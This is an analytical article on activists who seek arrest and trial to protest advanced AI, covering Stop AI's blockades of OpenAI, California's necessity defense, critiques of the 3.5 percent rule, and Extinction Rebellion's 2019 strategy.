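# Seeking arrest and jury trial as a strategy in protest against AI

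## The plan: from a blocked door to a jury

Some opponents of advanced AI deliberately break minor laws, expecting to be arrested, so that they can use the arrest and any trial to argue in public that the technology could kill everyone. This is a form of civil disobedience, the open and nonviolent breaking of a law for a political reason while accepting the legal consequences. Organizers call such a protest an "arrestable action", meaning that participants know in advance that the police may arrest them, usually for trespass or a similar offense. FOX 11 Los Angeles reported in *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* that before one demonstration in San Francisco, the organizers announced that six or more of them would sit down at the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and risk arrest.

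Defendants used their trials as platforms long before the protests against AI. Mohandas Gandhi, on trial for sedition in 1922, pleaded guilty and told the judge either to resign or to impose the most severe penalty. The Catonsville Nine, Catholic opponents of the Vietnam War, burned draft files in Maryland in 1968 and then explained their reasons to a jury, which convicted them. Unlike Gandhi, Stop AI, the San Francisco group behind the sit-ins at OpenAI, asks for an acquittal, and much of the difficulty of its plan comes from that goal.

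### Stop AI and its demand

The group began in 2024 with a dispute over lawbreaking. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been active in PauseAI, a protest network that started in the Netherlands in 2023 and bars its volunteers from breaking the law. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organization, as saying she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* gives PauseAI's account, which is that its leadership would not allow the two men to take illegal direct action.

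Reichstadter already had a record of such protest. In 2022, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), he went on a two-week hunger strike in Miami over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Morgan likens Stop AI's approach to that of two British climate groups, Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Neither founder belongs to the group now. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and Stop AI expelled Kirchner that November after its new leader, Matthew Hall, accused him of an assault and of giving up on nonviolence. The current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence, and they still organize protests at the companies' headquarters.

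Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Its members expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people. The group gives its reasons in the *Stop AI Proposal*, which it wrote in August 2024 and revised in February 2025. The group argues that once an AI can design new AI better than the best human researcher can, the AI may improve itself repeatedly, and nobody will be able to turn off the result. It also argues that no experiment can show beforehand that such a system will never develop goals incompatible with human survival, and notes that people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction.

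Experts disagree about all of this. Morgan notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and other leading companies have ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet some people consider the idea little more than fantasy, and those who take it seriously differ widely over how likely extinction is and how it would happen.

Any pressure that arrests generate would also have to be enough to make governments accept a very large demand. Stop AI wants them to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to disband any company devoted solely to building such models. It would eventually cap the computation used to train any neural network at 10<sup>12</sup> operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in a few seconds.

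### The steps

The fullest early account of the plan is Remmelt Ellen's forum post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). An episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, introduced Ellen as one of Stop AI's founders. The post comments line by line on a press release the group had just issued, which announced a sit-in for October 21, 2024, at the gate of an OpenAI office on Florida Street.

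Members sit down in front of the gate and the police arrest them. Each time they are released, they go back and block it again, until a court holds them in custody to await trial. At the trial they plead necessity, the defense that they broke the law to prevent something worse. Meanwhile the public hears why they did it. The *Stop AI Proposal* sets the larger goal of bringing 3.5 percent of the population into active protest, a threshold the group took from research on how movements overthrow governments.

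Stop AI's two texts mix together three theories of change, or accounts of how a sit-in would lead to a ban. The blockade may slow the company down, an acquittal may make further blockades lawful, or the publicity may draw enough people to form a mass movement. Each depends on different conditions, and some conditions that help one harm another.

The press release and the *Stop AI Proposal* both say that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. Commenting on that sentence, Ellen thought a small group could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to it, but that stopping development would take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labor, uses and hardware that AI companies depend on.

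His version is more believable. A blocked gate delays people on their way to work, but it does not interrupt a training run on computers in another state or affect OpenAI's competitors. To slow the field, blockers would have to close many entrances at several companies for long periods. Ellen himself expected data centers to be on private land, with security guards waiting.

The plan calls for people to keep blocking until a court locks them up, so the campaign loses the people it depends on. A campaign with hundreds of volunteers can replace them, but Ellen named two people, Kirchner and Reichstadter, who were ready to be arrested repeatedly. Stop AI argues that a few people can be enough, citing Just Stop Oil, which it credits with ending new British oil and gas licenses with the support of far less than 1 percent of the population.

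If the police just arrested the blockers and let them go each time, obstruction would become easier, as Ellen observed, but there would be no trial.

### What an acquittal would take

In its press release, the group said it hoped a successful necessity defense would let its members block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content". Ellen described a narrower outcome, in which a successful defense would leave them free to keep blocking OpenAI until it stopped causing increasing harm.

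Necessity is the argument that the law should excuse an offense because the defendant committed it to prevent a greater and imminent harm, as when a hiker breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. Stop AI's cases went to a state court in San Francisco, and California judges have a standard jury instruction that states the law jurors must apply to this defense. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a defendant must prove all six of these elements: (1) the defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone, (2) had no adequate legal alternative, (3) did not create a greater danger than the one avoided, (4) actually believed that the act was necessary, (5) a reasonable person would have believed the same, and (6) the defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

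Protesters who sit in at an office gate can easily meet some of these requirements. Nobody doubts that the members of Stop AI believe what they say, and sitting on a sidewalk creates no danger comparable to human extinction. It is harder to show an emergency, a lack of legal alternatives, and a connection between the act and the harm.

The court in *People v. Weber* (1984) wrote that the defense doesn't apply unless the defendant shows that the danger was imminent, and that every California authority requires a situation "of an emergency nature". When Stop AI announced a first trial date for January 2025, it said its defense rested on the claim that OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone. The word "could" makes this a weak claim of imminence, and the notice gave no date for the danger. The *Stop AI Proposal* goes further, suggesting that AI might begin to improve itself at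 any moment. But Ellen wrote in his post that AGI within a year made no sense to him. When a commenter, Vasco Grilo, put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at less than one in a million, Ellen replied that he agreed as far as AI was concerned.

It is hard to see how someone with that view could plead an emergency about extinction, and Ellen did not really propose to. He wanted the defense to rest on harms he thought OpenAI was already causing, such as training on personal and copyrighted data, lost creative work, disinformation and deepfakes, and environmental damage from computing. These harms are present, but a California appeals court, in a 2013 opinion reproduced in Alexi's *What is the legal test for the necessity defense?*, described the defense as covering emergencies "threatening physical harm", and copyright infringement is not one. The word "evil" in the jury instruction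 leaves a lawyer some room to argue. Extinction would be grave enough, but Stop AI can't show that it is near, and the present harms are mostly not physical.

The requirement that there be no legal alternative is no easier to meet. In *P. v. Pettway CA3* the defendant relied on an established California formula that makes necessity a possible defense when there is no time to turn to the authorities or when doing so would be futile. Stop AI would have to argue futility, and it has the beginnings of an argument. The *Stop AI Proposal* calls the American government tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI, and cites a 2023 poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. But a prosecutor can use the same poll to argue that if most voters already agree, petitions, elections and lawful marches look like promising alternatives. These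 methods are not futile just because they have not succeeded yet, and people in PauseAI who are concerned about the same danger use them.

Another question is whether blocking a gate prevents any harm. The defendant must have acted to avert the harm, and a reasonable person must have thought the act necessary for that. But the group says near the start of the *Stop AI Proposal* that the purpose of its protests and civil resistance is to raise public awareness. (Civil resistance is an organized campaign of nonviolent pressure, which can include strikes and boycotts as well as civil disobedience.) An act meant to raise awareness prevents extinction only if the public notices, is persuaded, and puts pressure on legislators, who then pass a ban that works. Breaking the window saves the hiker much more directly. Seeking publicity also hurts the chance of acquittal, because evidence that a sit-in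 was meant to send a message weakens the claim that it was meant to avert the harm.

Judges also have reason to be cautious because sincere people believe in many different catastrophes. In *People v. Weber*, the court warned that accepting a necessity defense on the facts of that case would mean that "markets may be pillaged".

Jurors may never weigh any of this, because the judge first decides whether they will hear the defense. Typically the prosecutor asks before trial for an order excluding it, and the defense lawyer then describes the evidence the defendant would offer. In the federal courts of the western states, the judge reads that evidence in the light most favorable to the defendant and keeps the defense from the jury if the evidence fails to establish any element, according to the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*. California's state judges likewise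 decide whether the evidence warrants a necessity instruction. The defendant in *P. v. Pettway CA3* argued on appeal that his own testimony had required the trial judge to give one.

A judge who ruled against Stop AI could exclude expert witnesses on extinction, and the jurors would then have to decide only whether the defendants had blocked a door. The jurors could still acquit defendants they thought had broken the law, which lawyers call jury nullification, but the judge would not tell them this and the defense could not ask them to do it.

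Even if the defendants won, the verdict would not do what the press release promised. A reader named Jason, who said he had been a clerk at an appeals court, explained why in a comment under Ellen's post. An acquittal in a trial court generally does not bind any other court. Binding precedent comes from appeals courts, and an acquittal never reaches one, because the prosecution cannot appeal it and the defendants have nothing to appeal. The defendants would therefore have to lose at trial before they could change the law. Even a favorable precedent would only protect them from conviction. The police could still carry them away from the gate, and OpenAI could still sue them for damages.

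Ellen took this well. He had already doubted that one verdict would let the group keep protesting without consequences, and he regarded removal by the police as part of the process. He had not considered a civil suit, which he thought might be a serious risk to the organizers but might also be a chance to air the case against OpenAI. He also believed the gate opened onto a public sidewalk, in which case the blockers would not be on the company's land.

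Jason did allow for precedent in a looser sense, in that a prosecutor who has lost one such case may decide not to bring the next. This is probably the only realistic way Stop AI could get the legal blockades it hopes for, and it would presumably take more than one acquittal.

### Publicity and the 99 percent claim

Recruitment through publicity depends least on the courts, because a conviction can make news just as an acquittal can, and a jail sentence may make more. In November 2025, after an investigator from the public defender's office served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on a theater stage, the group announced that for the first time "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction, as Morgan reports. A member quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* credited the blockades with drawing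 attention around the world.

Once the protest has attention, reporters still have to report the argument as well as the stunt, and some of the audience has to be convinced and then join in. In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. Ellen expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about superintelligence, and he noted that answering a poll takes little effort. Another reader, MaxRa, feared that the protest had come too soon and would bring ridicule, because neither the public nor the press saw an immediate danger. MaxRa suggested waiting for some concrete harm. Ellen answered that the harms had already begun.

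Readers objected most strongly to the press release's claim that the probability of AGI causing human extinction was more than 99 percent, which Stop AI based on the fact that nobody can prove the opposite. One reader regretted the claim because even the group's natural supporters in PauseAI would now have to explain that they agreed with Stop AI in general but did not think extinction was certain. Another, titotal, predicted in a comment on Ellen's post that people would see the figure, check what experts think, and find that only a fringe believes it, even among those who worry about AI. Climate protesters, titotal added, can at least point to a large body of science.

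Ellen thanked titotal and wrote that he broadly agreed. He conceded the point about the press release but did not withdraw the figure, for which he had a different argument from his colleagues'. He argued that machinery complex enough to run an economy will sometimes fail in ways that its controls do not catch. If every year carries the same small probability *p* of a failure that kills everyone, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If *p* is 1 percent, for example, the cumulative risk passes 99 percent after about 459 years.

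The argument is weak because it assumes that *p* stays constant. One reader objected that a capable system would look for ways to make such failures rarer. If the yearly risks fall fast enough for their sum to remain finite, extinction never becomes certain. Ellen replied that there are limits to how well any system can track and correct its own effects on the world, which amounts to saying that *p* has a floor above zero. He may be right, but he had no mathematical proof, and without one the figure of 99 percent expresses a conviction. The argument would be useless in court in any case, because a risk that builds up over an unknown and possibly very long period is close to the opposite of an emergency.

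Stop AI also wrote in the release that AI experts put the chance of extinction at 14 to 30 percent. Ellen pointed out that his colleague had combined numbers from two surveys, one of them small and self-selected. Oscar Sykes, another reader, added that 14 percent was a mean, which a minority of very worried respondents can pull upward, and that the median answer was 5 percent. Ellen admitted the mistake. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI cited a risk of 19 percent from a poll of 2,778 AI researchers.

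A reader called ClimateDoc doubted that the exaggeration would hurt the group much, replying to titotal that Extinction Rebellion also goes beyond what scientists say about extinction and has grown regardless. Even a five percent chance that everyone dies would be alarming, and a group that wanted to recruit widely could have built its case on that.

The group's leaders later changed the message, though for a different reason. Hall, whom members elected in the autumn of 2025, said that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Under him, Stop AI began to talk about more than extinction. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, told Morgan that the group now also campaigns on autonomous weapons, surveillance, AI's use of resources, and job losses.

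## The 3.5 percent rule and what its data show

Stop AI took its recruiting target from a study of revolutions. The 3.5 percent rule is the claim that a campaign almost always succeeds if at least 3.5 percent of the population takes part at its peak. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, announced the figure in 2013 and has since qualified it heavily. Climate and AI protesters have applied the rule to aims quite different from those of the campaigns it was based on.

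### From a book to a slogan

In a talk, Chenoweth (2013) recalled arriving at a 2006 workshop on nonviolent resistance believing that nonviolence might win labor rights or environmental reforms but generally could not bring down a dictator. Maria Stephan, who was also there, challenged Chenoweth to prove it. Chenoweth spent two years collecting cases, and in 2011 the two published *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which found that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

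According to *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020), Chenoweth worked out the 3.5 percent figure after the book, using the same data, while preparing a workshop for activists. Chenoweth told the audience in Boulder that researchers used to say no government could survive if 5 percent of its people mobilized against it, but that the real threshold was probably lower. No campaign in the data had failed after reaching 3.5 percent, and many had succeeded with far fewer people.

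The claim lost some of its context as it spread. In 2019 Robson wrote in *The '3.5% rule'*, published by BBC Future, that protests involving 3.5 percent of the population had "never failed to bring about change", but Chenoweth had counted only a few kinds of change.

### What the researchers counted

The original dataset covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least a thousand observed participants. Nearly all were maximalist campaigns, meaning they sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. The researchers counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal and had a discernible effect on the outcome, a limited success if it won only significant concessions, and a failure otherwise. Sources differ on how soon a campaign had to achieve its goal to count as a success. Matthews gives a limit of two years from the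 end of the campaign, while the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, quotes a definition that allows one year from the peak.

To measure participation, the researchers divided the largest number of people observed at a single event, usually a mass demonstration, by the country's population. If a movement brings out a different 1 percent of the population on each of four weekends, it scores 1 percent, not 4. Chenoweth's talk confused many people by referring to "active and sustained participation", although a note to the published text explains that the figure is a peak. Tanner (2021) wrote in *The rule of 3.5% has been broken* that the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere had always taught its members the "sustained" version.

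Crowd counts are also rough. During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the public radio station KCUR (2019) reported that nearly 5 percent of residents had marched by the police count and nearly 30 percent by the organizers' count. Both figures exceed 3.5 percent, but an error that large could easily lead researchers to misjudge whether a smaller campaign had reached the threshold.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 628 maximalist campaigns through 2019, of which 565 had ended. Among these, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded outright, 16 percent had limited success and 33 percent failed. For violent campaigns the figures were 26, 12 and 61 percent. The nonviolent success rate reached 65 percent in the 1990s but has been under 34 percent since 2010. The average campaign has also shrunk, from a peak of 2.7 percent of the population in the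 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010.

Even the basic finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones is less secure than its reputation suggests. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight main regressions from the 2011 book. The link between nonviolence and success was statistically significant in five, two of them only at the lenient 10 percent level. Dworschak was more worried about missing cases. A failed protest campaign may leave much less evidence than the bodies and newspaper reports left by a failed insurgency, so historical datasets tend to omit nonviolent failures. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq searched South America for omitted campaigns and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the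 book's main finding.

Chenoweth and Stephan had anticipated the problem. They tested an extreme case that counted half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still did not succeed more often than nonviolent ones. But that test compared raw success rates and did not adjust for other differences between the campaigns.

The missing cases matter less for the 3.5 percent rule itself, because historians are unlikely to overlook a failed uprising that involved one person in every 29. They probably do overlook small failures, and nobody knows how many small campaigns lost without being recorded. That should worry a small group like Stop AI, which might take comfort from Chenoweth's remark that many campaigns won with far less than 3.5 percent.

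### The exceptions

In April 2020 Chenoweth published a short paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, which reports that a nonviolent movement in Bahrain appears to have failed decisively between 2011 and 2014, although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Tanner, who read the paper for Direct Action Everywhere, lists a second exception, Brunei in 1962, where 4 percent took part. The Brunei revolt was armed, which is presumably why Chenoweth's summary mentions only Bahrain as a nonviolent failure. Both movements opposed monarchs who had strong foreign support, and both countries are small. Brunei had fewer than 100,000 people at the time, so 4 percent was fewer than 4,000 people.

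Two exceptions matter even though the rule was drawn from hundreds of cases, because the way Chenoweth derived it makes it sensitive to single cases. In any list of campaigns, none fail above the participation level of the largest failure, so the original figure depended on the size of one or two failed campaigns. Adding Bahrain to the list raises that level past 6 percent. This method doesn't show that governments become weaker at 3.5 percent participation than at 3 percent.

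Few campaigns become that large, and a perfect record over a few cases proves little. Suppose twenty campaigns had passed the threshold and all had succeeded. If each had a 14 percent chance of failing, all twenty would still succeed about one time in twenty, since 0.86<sup>20</sup> is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, such a record could not rule out a failure rate of about 14 percent.

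More recent cases may weaken the rule further. *The "3.5% rule" needs protesting* (The New European, 2023) cites Hong Kong and Belarus as huge movements that achieved nothing. But the Hong Kong government did withdraw the extradition bill that had started the protests, though Beijing then imposed a national security law. The article's figure for Belarus, 10 percent or more of the population, looks high, since most press estimates of the largest marches in Minsk in 2020 were around 200,000 people, or about 2 percent.

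According to Chenoweth's paper, most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent, so reaching the threshold is unnecessary for success as well as insufficient. Chenoweth now describes the rule as a tendency and a rule of thumb, and thinks momentum, organization, strategic leadership and staying power are probably as important as numbers. A movement often needs these before it can mobilize 3.5 percent of the population.

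Chenoweth also insists that the figure describes past movements and should not be used as a formula for new ones. The organizers in the dataset had never heard of the rule. They were trying to win public support, and the crowds came as a result. Nobody knows whether reaching 3.5 percent would have the same effect for a group that aimed directly for that number, and Chenoweth warns that such a group might end up as a "loud but wildly unpopular minority".

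The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 give an idea of how many supporters a movement usually has for each protester. Brown (2023) notes that 67 percent of Americans supported the movement that summer, while about 6 percent took part in a demonstration, a ratio of roughly eleven to one. At the same ratio, a movement with 3.5 percent of the country protesting would have the support of almost 40 percent.

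### Do crowds cause victory?

Large crowds may help bring governments down, but people may also join a crowd because the government is already falling. *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) criticizes the rule for leaving out the question of when so many people are able to protest peacefully.

Suppose there are 100 uprisings, 20 against governments that will collapse whatever the protesters do and 80 against governments that are secure. People can sense which governments will collapse, and they come out in large numbers only against those. The crowd passes 3.5 percent of the population in, say, 15 of those 20 countries and nowhere else. A researcher would find that every campaign above the threshold had won, even though the crowds had caused none of the victories. Activists who gathered 3.5 percent against one of the secure governments by sheer effort would still lose.

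Real people behave somewhat like this. Chenoweth asked the Boulder audience to imagine a neighbor in a police state inviting them to a demonstration at eight o'clock. Chenoweth would wait until half past, look out of the window, and stay home if six people were in the square but perhaps go if there were 6,000. People judge the danger and the chances of success before they join, so the size of a crowd partly reflects how strong the campaign already looks.

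A similar problem affects the comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns. A commenter in the online discussion *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* imagined causes whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Those with less than a 10 percent chance turn to violence, which triples their chance. Nonviolent campaigns would then succeed 55 percent of the time and violent ones only 15 percent, even though violence helped every campaign that used it.

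According to another participant in that discussion, Chenoweth's answer is that the outside conditions likely to affect a campaign's chances did not predict whether it chose nonviolence. Chenoweth's article of July 2020 adds that the advantage of nonviolence remains after accounting for a regime's type, military strength and use of repression. These are serious replies, but they concern the choice between violence and nonviolence. The 3.5 percent rule depends on why some nonviolent crowds became so much larger than others, which these replies do not explain.

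There is some direct evidence that crowds matter. When hundreds of thousands of Serbs came to Belgrade in 2000 to force out Slobodan Milosevic, police officers ignored an order to shoot, and one later explained that he knew his children were in the crowd. The larger the crowd, the more officers will have relatives in it. So crowds probably cause some victories, but expected victories also draw crowds. The 3.5 percent figure mixes the two effects, so we can't tell from it what an extra million marchers would achieve.

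### From dictatorships to democracies

Kyle Matthews studied how Extinction Rebellion, the British climate movement known for mass arrests in London, used the research. He was a member of its branch in Dunedin, New Zealand, and wanted the movement to succeed. His main objection is that the evidence comes from the wrong kind of conflict. The dataset contains no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy. It also has no strikes for better pay or campaigns for environmental laws. Germany and Poland are included because of resistance to foreign occupation or Soviet rule.

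Chenoweth agreed about this limit in a 2016 radio interview that Matthews quotes, saying "we don't know yet" whether campaigns for goals such as economic reform or indigenous rights succeed at similar rates. Oddly, Chenoweth had started with the opposite doubt. At the 2006 workshop, Chenoweth assumed that nonviolence could win reforms but doubted that it could topple dictators. The research showed that it could, and activists then used that research as evidence about reforms.

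The difference matters because elected governments can respond to protest in more ways. A dictator facing a mass movement often has few options besides force, which may bring out more protesters and cause soldiers to change sides. An elected government can accept part of the movement's demand, offer its leaders positions, or send the issue to a committee. Matthews argues that a movement in a democracy therefore does better with varied tactics, including some that Extinction Rebellion had dismissed, such as lobbying.

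A campaign against AI also has a different goal from the protests in Manila and Belgrade, where the crowds wanted a ruler to leave and won once he did. Private companies build AI, and they could keep training their models even if an American government fell. Stop AI needs a government that stays in power, passes a ban and enforces it permanently.

New Zealand came close to providing a test of the rule. Organizers of the climate strike on September 27, 2019 estimated that 170,000 people took part, almost exactly 3.5 percent of the population, and Greenpeace there announced that this was "enough to change our world". Six weeks later Parliament passed a bill, which the government had introduced in May, committing the country to net zero carbon emissions by 2050. The strike may have made the bill easier to pass, but no one can say that it would have failed without the strike.

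Even so, large numbers may well help in a democracy. The Commons Library lists three ways a crowd can produce change: it disrupts normal life, shows that many more people sympathize, and encourages members of the elite to break ranks. Elected politicians have at least as much reason as dictators to care how many people sympathize, because sympathizers vote. Chenoweth's article also describes Puerto Rico, where an elected governor resigned in July 2019 after hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated and many stopped work. The island has just over three million people, so the protests involved well over 3.5 percent of the population.

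The Puerto Rican protesters wanted one man to resign, a goal much closer to those in the dataset than a ban on a technology is. Still, their success is evidence against the view that mass protest is pointless where people can vote. Tanner sensibly argued that Direct Action Everywhere should stop promising that it would win at 3.5 percent but keep trying to bring ordinary people into nonviolent action, because the number needed is probably well short of a majority. Her argument supports the idea that bigger protests are better, but not any particular threshold or a plan to win over 3.5 percent of the public while annoying everyone else.

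### How the protesters put it

Extinction Rebellion made stronger claims for the rule than Chenoweth had. Matthews found that the group stated on its American website that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" when 3.5 percent of a population resists for long enough. A video from the New York branch displayed the words "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Roger Hallam, one of the founders, conceded that success was "not guaranteed", but then called anyone who denied it would happen "completely social scientifically illiterate". He added that it would be the first time this had happened in a Western democracy.

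At other times, Extinction Rebellion treated 3.5 percent as necessary for victory, whereas Chenoweth had presented it in the talk as sufficient. Brown quotes the movement's website as saying that "we need the involvement of 3.5% of the population to succeed", which in Britain means about two million people. Another founder, Gail Bradbrook, gave a range of 1 to 3.4 percent. Matthews found only one significant challenge to the rule within Extinction Rebellion, from a spokesman, Rupert Read. Read argued in 2019 that the successful movements had reached 3.5 percent as a side effect of speaking to a broad public, without ever aiming for it.

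Stop AI wrote its proposal after this criticism, and its wording is more careful in places. The group says that 3.5 percent participation has "a very high success rate at overthrowing a tyrannical government", which is close to what Chenoweth's research found, and that it mentions the statistic only to show the power of peaceful protest. But it then makes the number its plan, stating that if it reaches the threshold "we can stop AI development". Its only link between the evidence about dictatorships and its own campaign is its claim that the American government is tyrannical. Even if one accepts that claim, the United States holds contested elections, so the response of Milosevic's police state is weak evidence of how the American government would respond. Stop AI also says that it would prefer amicable relations with governments, which is hard to reconcile with a theory about overthrowing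 them.

Unlike Extinction Rebellion's video, the proposal says that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either", but that it is worth trying if everyone will otherwise die. This is a better argument than the statistic because it holds even if the chance of success is low, as long as civil disobedience has a better chance than the other things the same people could do with their time.

Stop AI plans to mobilize 3.5 percent of the US population and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments if those governments will not listen. Chenoweth's data are more relevant to those countries than to the United States. But 3.5 percent of China's population is about 49 million people, and nonviolent campaigns against governments have succeeded less often since 2010 than before.

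### Twelve million people

The United States has about 343 million people, so the 3.5 percent target is about 12 million. A group that starts with 20 members would have to double log<sub>2</sub>(12,000,000 / 20), or about 19.2, times to reach it. After nineteen doublings it would have 10.5 million members.

If the group doubled every six months, this would take almost ten years. Stop AI believes AGI may be only a year or two away, and to grow that much in two years, the group would have to double every five and a half weeks. The later doublings are also much harder than the early ones. Twenty activists can find another twenty among their friends, but the nineteenth doubling requires more than five million new people, nearly all of them strangers to the original group.

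Arrests make this kind of growth harder in one respect. Chenoweth attributes the size of nonviolent movements to how easy they are to join. Old people, children and people who dislike risk can all take part, because there is safety in numbers. An arrestable action, by contrast, relies on a few people who will accept a criminal record. To help bring out 12 million people, sit-ins would have to draw attention to other protests that most people feel safe attending.

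Americans have recently held protests large enough to compare with the 3.5 percent target. The "No Kings" demonstrations against President Donald Trump took place in thousands of towns at once, beginning on June 14, 2025. Chenoweth's team at the Harvard Kennedy School estimated the turnout that day. Strength In Numbers also estimated it in *"No Kings Day" protests turn out millions* (2025), using reports from officials, the press and social media. For the later rounds, the available figures come from the organizers, as reported by Fortune (2026) and Education International in *Educators join millions for day of mass protest against the Trump Administration* (2026).

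| Date | Source | Estimated turnout | Share of 343 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2025 | Chenoweth's team, Harvard Kennedy School | 2 to 4.8 million | 0.6 to 1.4% |
| June 14, 2025 | Strength In Numbers | 4 to 6 million | 1.2 to 1.7% |
| June 14, 2025 | Organizers, in Fortune | more than 5 million | about 1.5% |
| October 2025 | Organizers, in Fortune | 7 million | 2.0% |
| March 28, 2026 | Organizers, in Education International | more than 8 million | about 2.3% |

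The organizers' figure for June 2025 is above the top of the Harvard range, so their later figures may also be too high. Even if those figures are right, the largest day of protest, in March, drew only two-thirds of the people needed to reach 3.5 percent. The protesters also had advantages that opponents of AI lack, including a famous target whom many of them already disliked and a national coalition that could arrange more than 3,000 local events.

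No round came near 12 million people, so the protests do not show whether the rule would hold in the United States. Millions of people did march without getting an immediate concession. Mazumdaru and Oelofse (2026), in *'No Kings' protests*, report that the White House dismissed the March demonstrations as the work of "leftist funding networks". Trump stayed in office. KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026) describes the coalition's fourth round, on October 17, as a change of strategy from street protest to getting people to vote early in the midterms.

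Estimates of that day's turnout differ greatly. *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (San Francisco Bay Times, 2026) put it at 9 million, which would make it the largest round. *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls* (Froomkin, 2026) called it "vastly smaller" than the first three. Froomkin is almost certainly right. News From The States' *In the nation's capital, rallygoers hoist umbrellas* (2026) reported a couple of hundred people in Washington, where one would expect a large crowd, and 9 million is what organizers had predicted for March.

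The smaller event may still have done some good. Leah Greenberg, a founder of Indivisible, one of the groups behind the protests, said early voting was up from the 2022 midterms by about 32 percent nationally and 51 percent in zip codes that had hosted a No Kings event. But people hold such events where many of their neighbors are already eager to vote, so part of that difference would probably have appeared without the events.

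## Extinction Rebellion in London, 2019: arrest in large numbers

Extinction Rebellion's founders planned to start with a few thousand people who would sit in the streets of London and let the police arrest them without resistance. They thought this could set off a much larger movement. They found a few thousand people willing to do it twice in 2019, but Extinction Rebellion never came near two million people, 3.5 percent of Britain's population.

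### Why the founders wanted arrests

Extinction Rebellion began inside Rising Up!, a small activist network whose earlier protests had mostly gone unnoticed. Roger Hallam, a member, circulated a strategy paper in December 2017. According to Carvalho and Gardner in *Extinction Rebellion*, a scholarly overview of the movement, he argued that the truth about climate change might make most people stop listening but would frighten 1 to 5 percent into acting. He wanted the campaign to ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. The campaign launched in October 2018 with three demands: that the government tell the truth about the climate, bring net carbon emissions to zero by 2025, and hand climate policy to a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly selected members of the public.

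In *Common Sense for the 21st Century*, Hallam (2019) proposed that 5,000 to 10,000 people occupy the center of the capital and stay there day after day. He expected more people to join if the government left them alone and the disruption continued, and still more if arrests made the news. If police arrested 1,000 people in a day, to use his example, and five million others heard about it, one in 5,000 of those would be enough to replace everyone in custody. He thought major political change would be within reach once a few hundred thousand people were breaking the law or supporting those who did.

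Hallam wrote that a government facing such protest would very likely collapse or make structural changes after one or two weeks, a claim that Peace News called baseless. His historical examples are real but don't closely resemble his own case. In Leipzig, demonstrations grew from about 6,500 people to more than 100,000 in the autumn of 1989, but the East German government was already losing Soviet support. In Birmingham, Alabama, thousands of children marched and went to jail in 1963 for concessions that one city's officials and shop owners could grant.

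*A New Climate Movement* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) quotes a presentation in which Extinction Rebellion said it wanted to "overwhelm police resources", which meant stretching the force, running up its costs and filling its cells. Hallam also considered how the protesters looked to the public. He expected onlookers to resent people who only held up traffic, but to feel some respect for people who suffered for a belief. He therefore advised against locks and chains, because a person who just sits in the road looks more vulnerable, and he wanted the old and the young to take part.

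Volunteers had to stay nonviolent and be polite to the police. Hallam wanted them to know the dates well in advance, so they could take time off work, tell their families, and prepare for arrest and possibly prison. He hoped a few would already be in prison when the main protest began. He suggested that defendants could get there by ignoring the judge and giving a long speech about the climate until the court jailed them for contempt. He thought a long sentence would make national news, and anyone given a short one could return to protesting as soon as they were released.

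Organizers met police officers beforehand to explain their plans, because Hallam thought rough treatment would drive inexperienced protesters away for good. He estimated that about 80 percent of those who took part when the campaign blocked five London bridges in November 2018 had never done anything like it.

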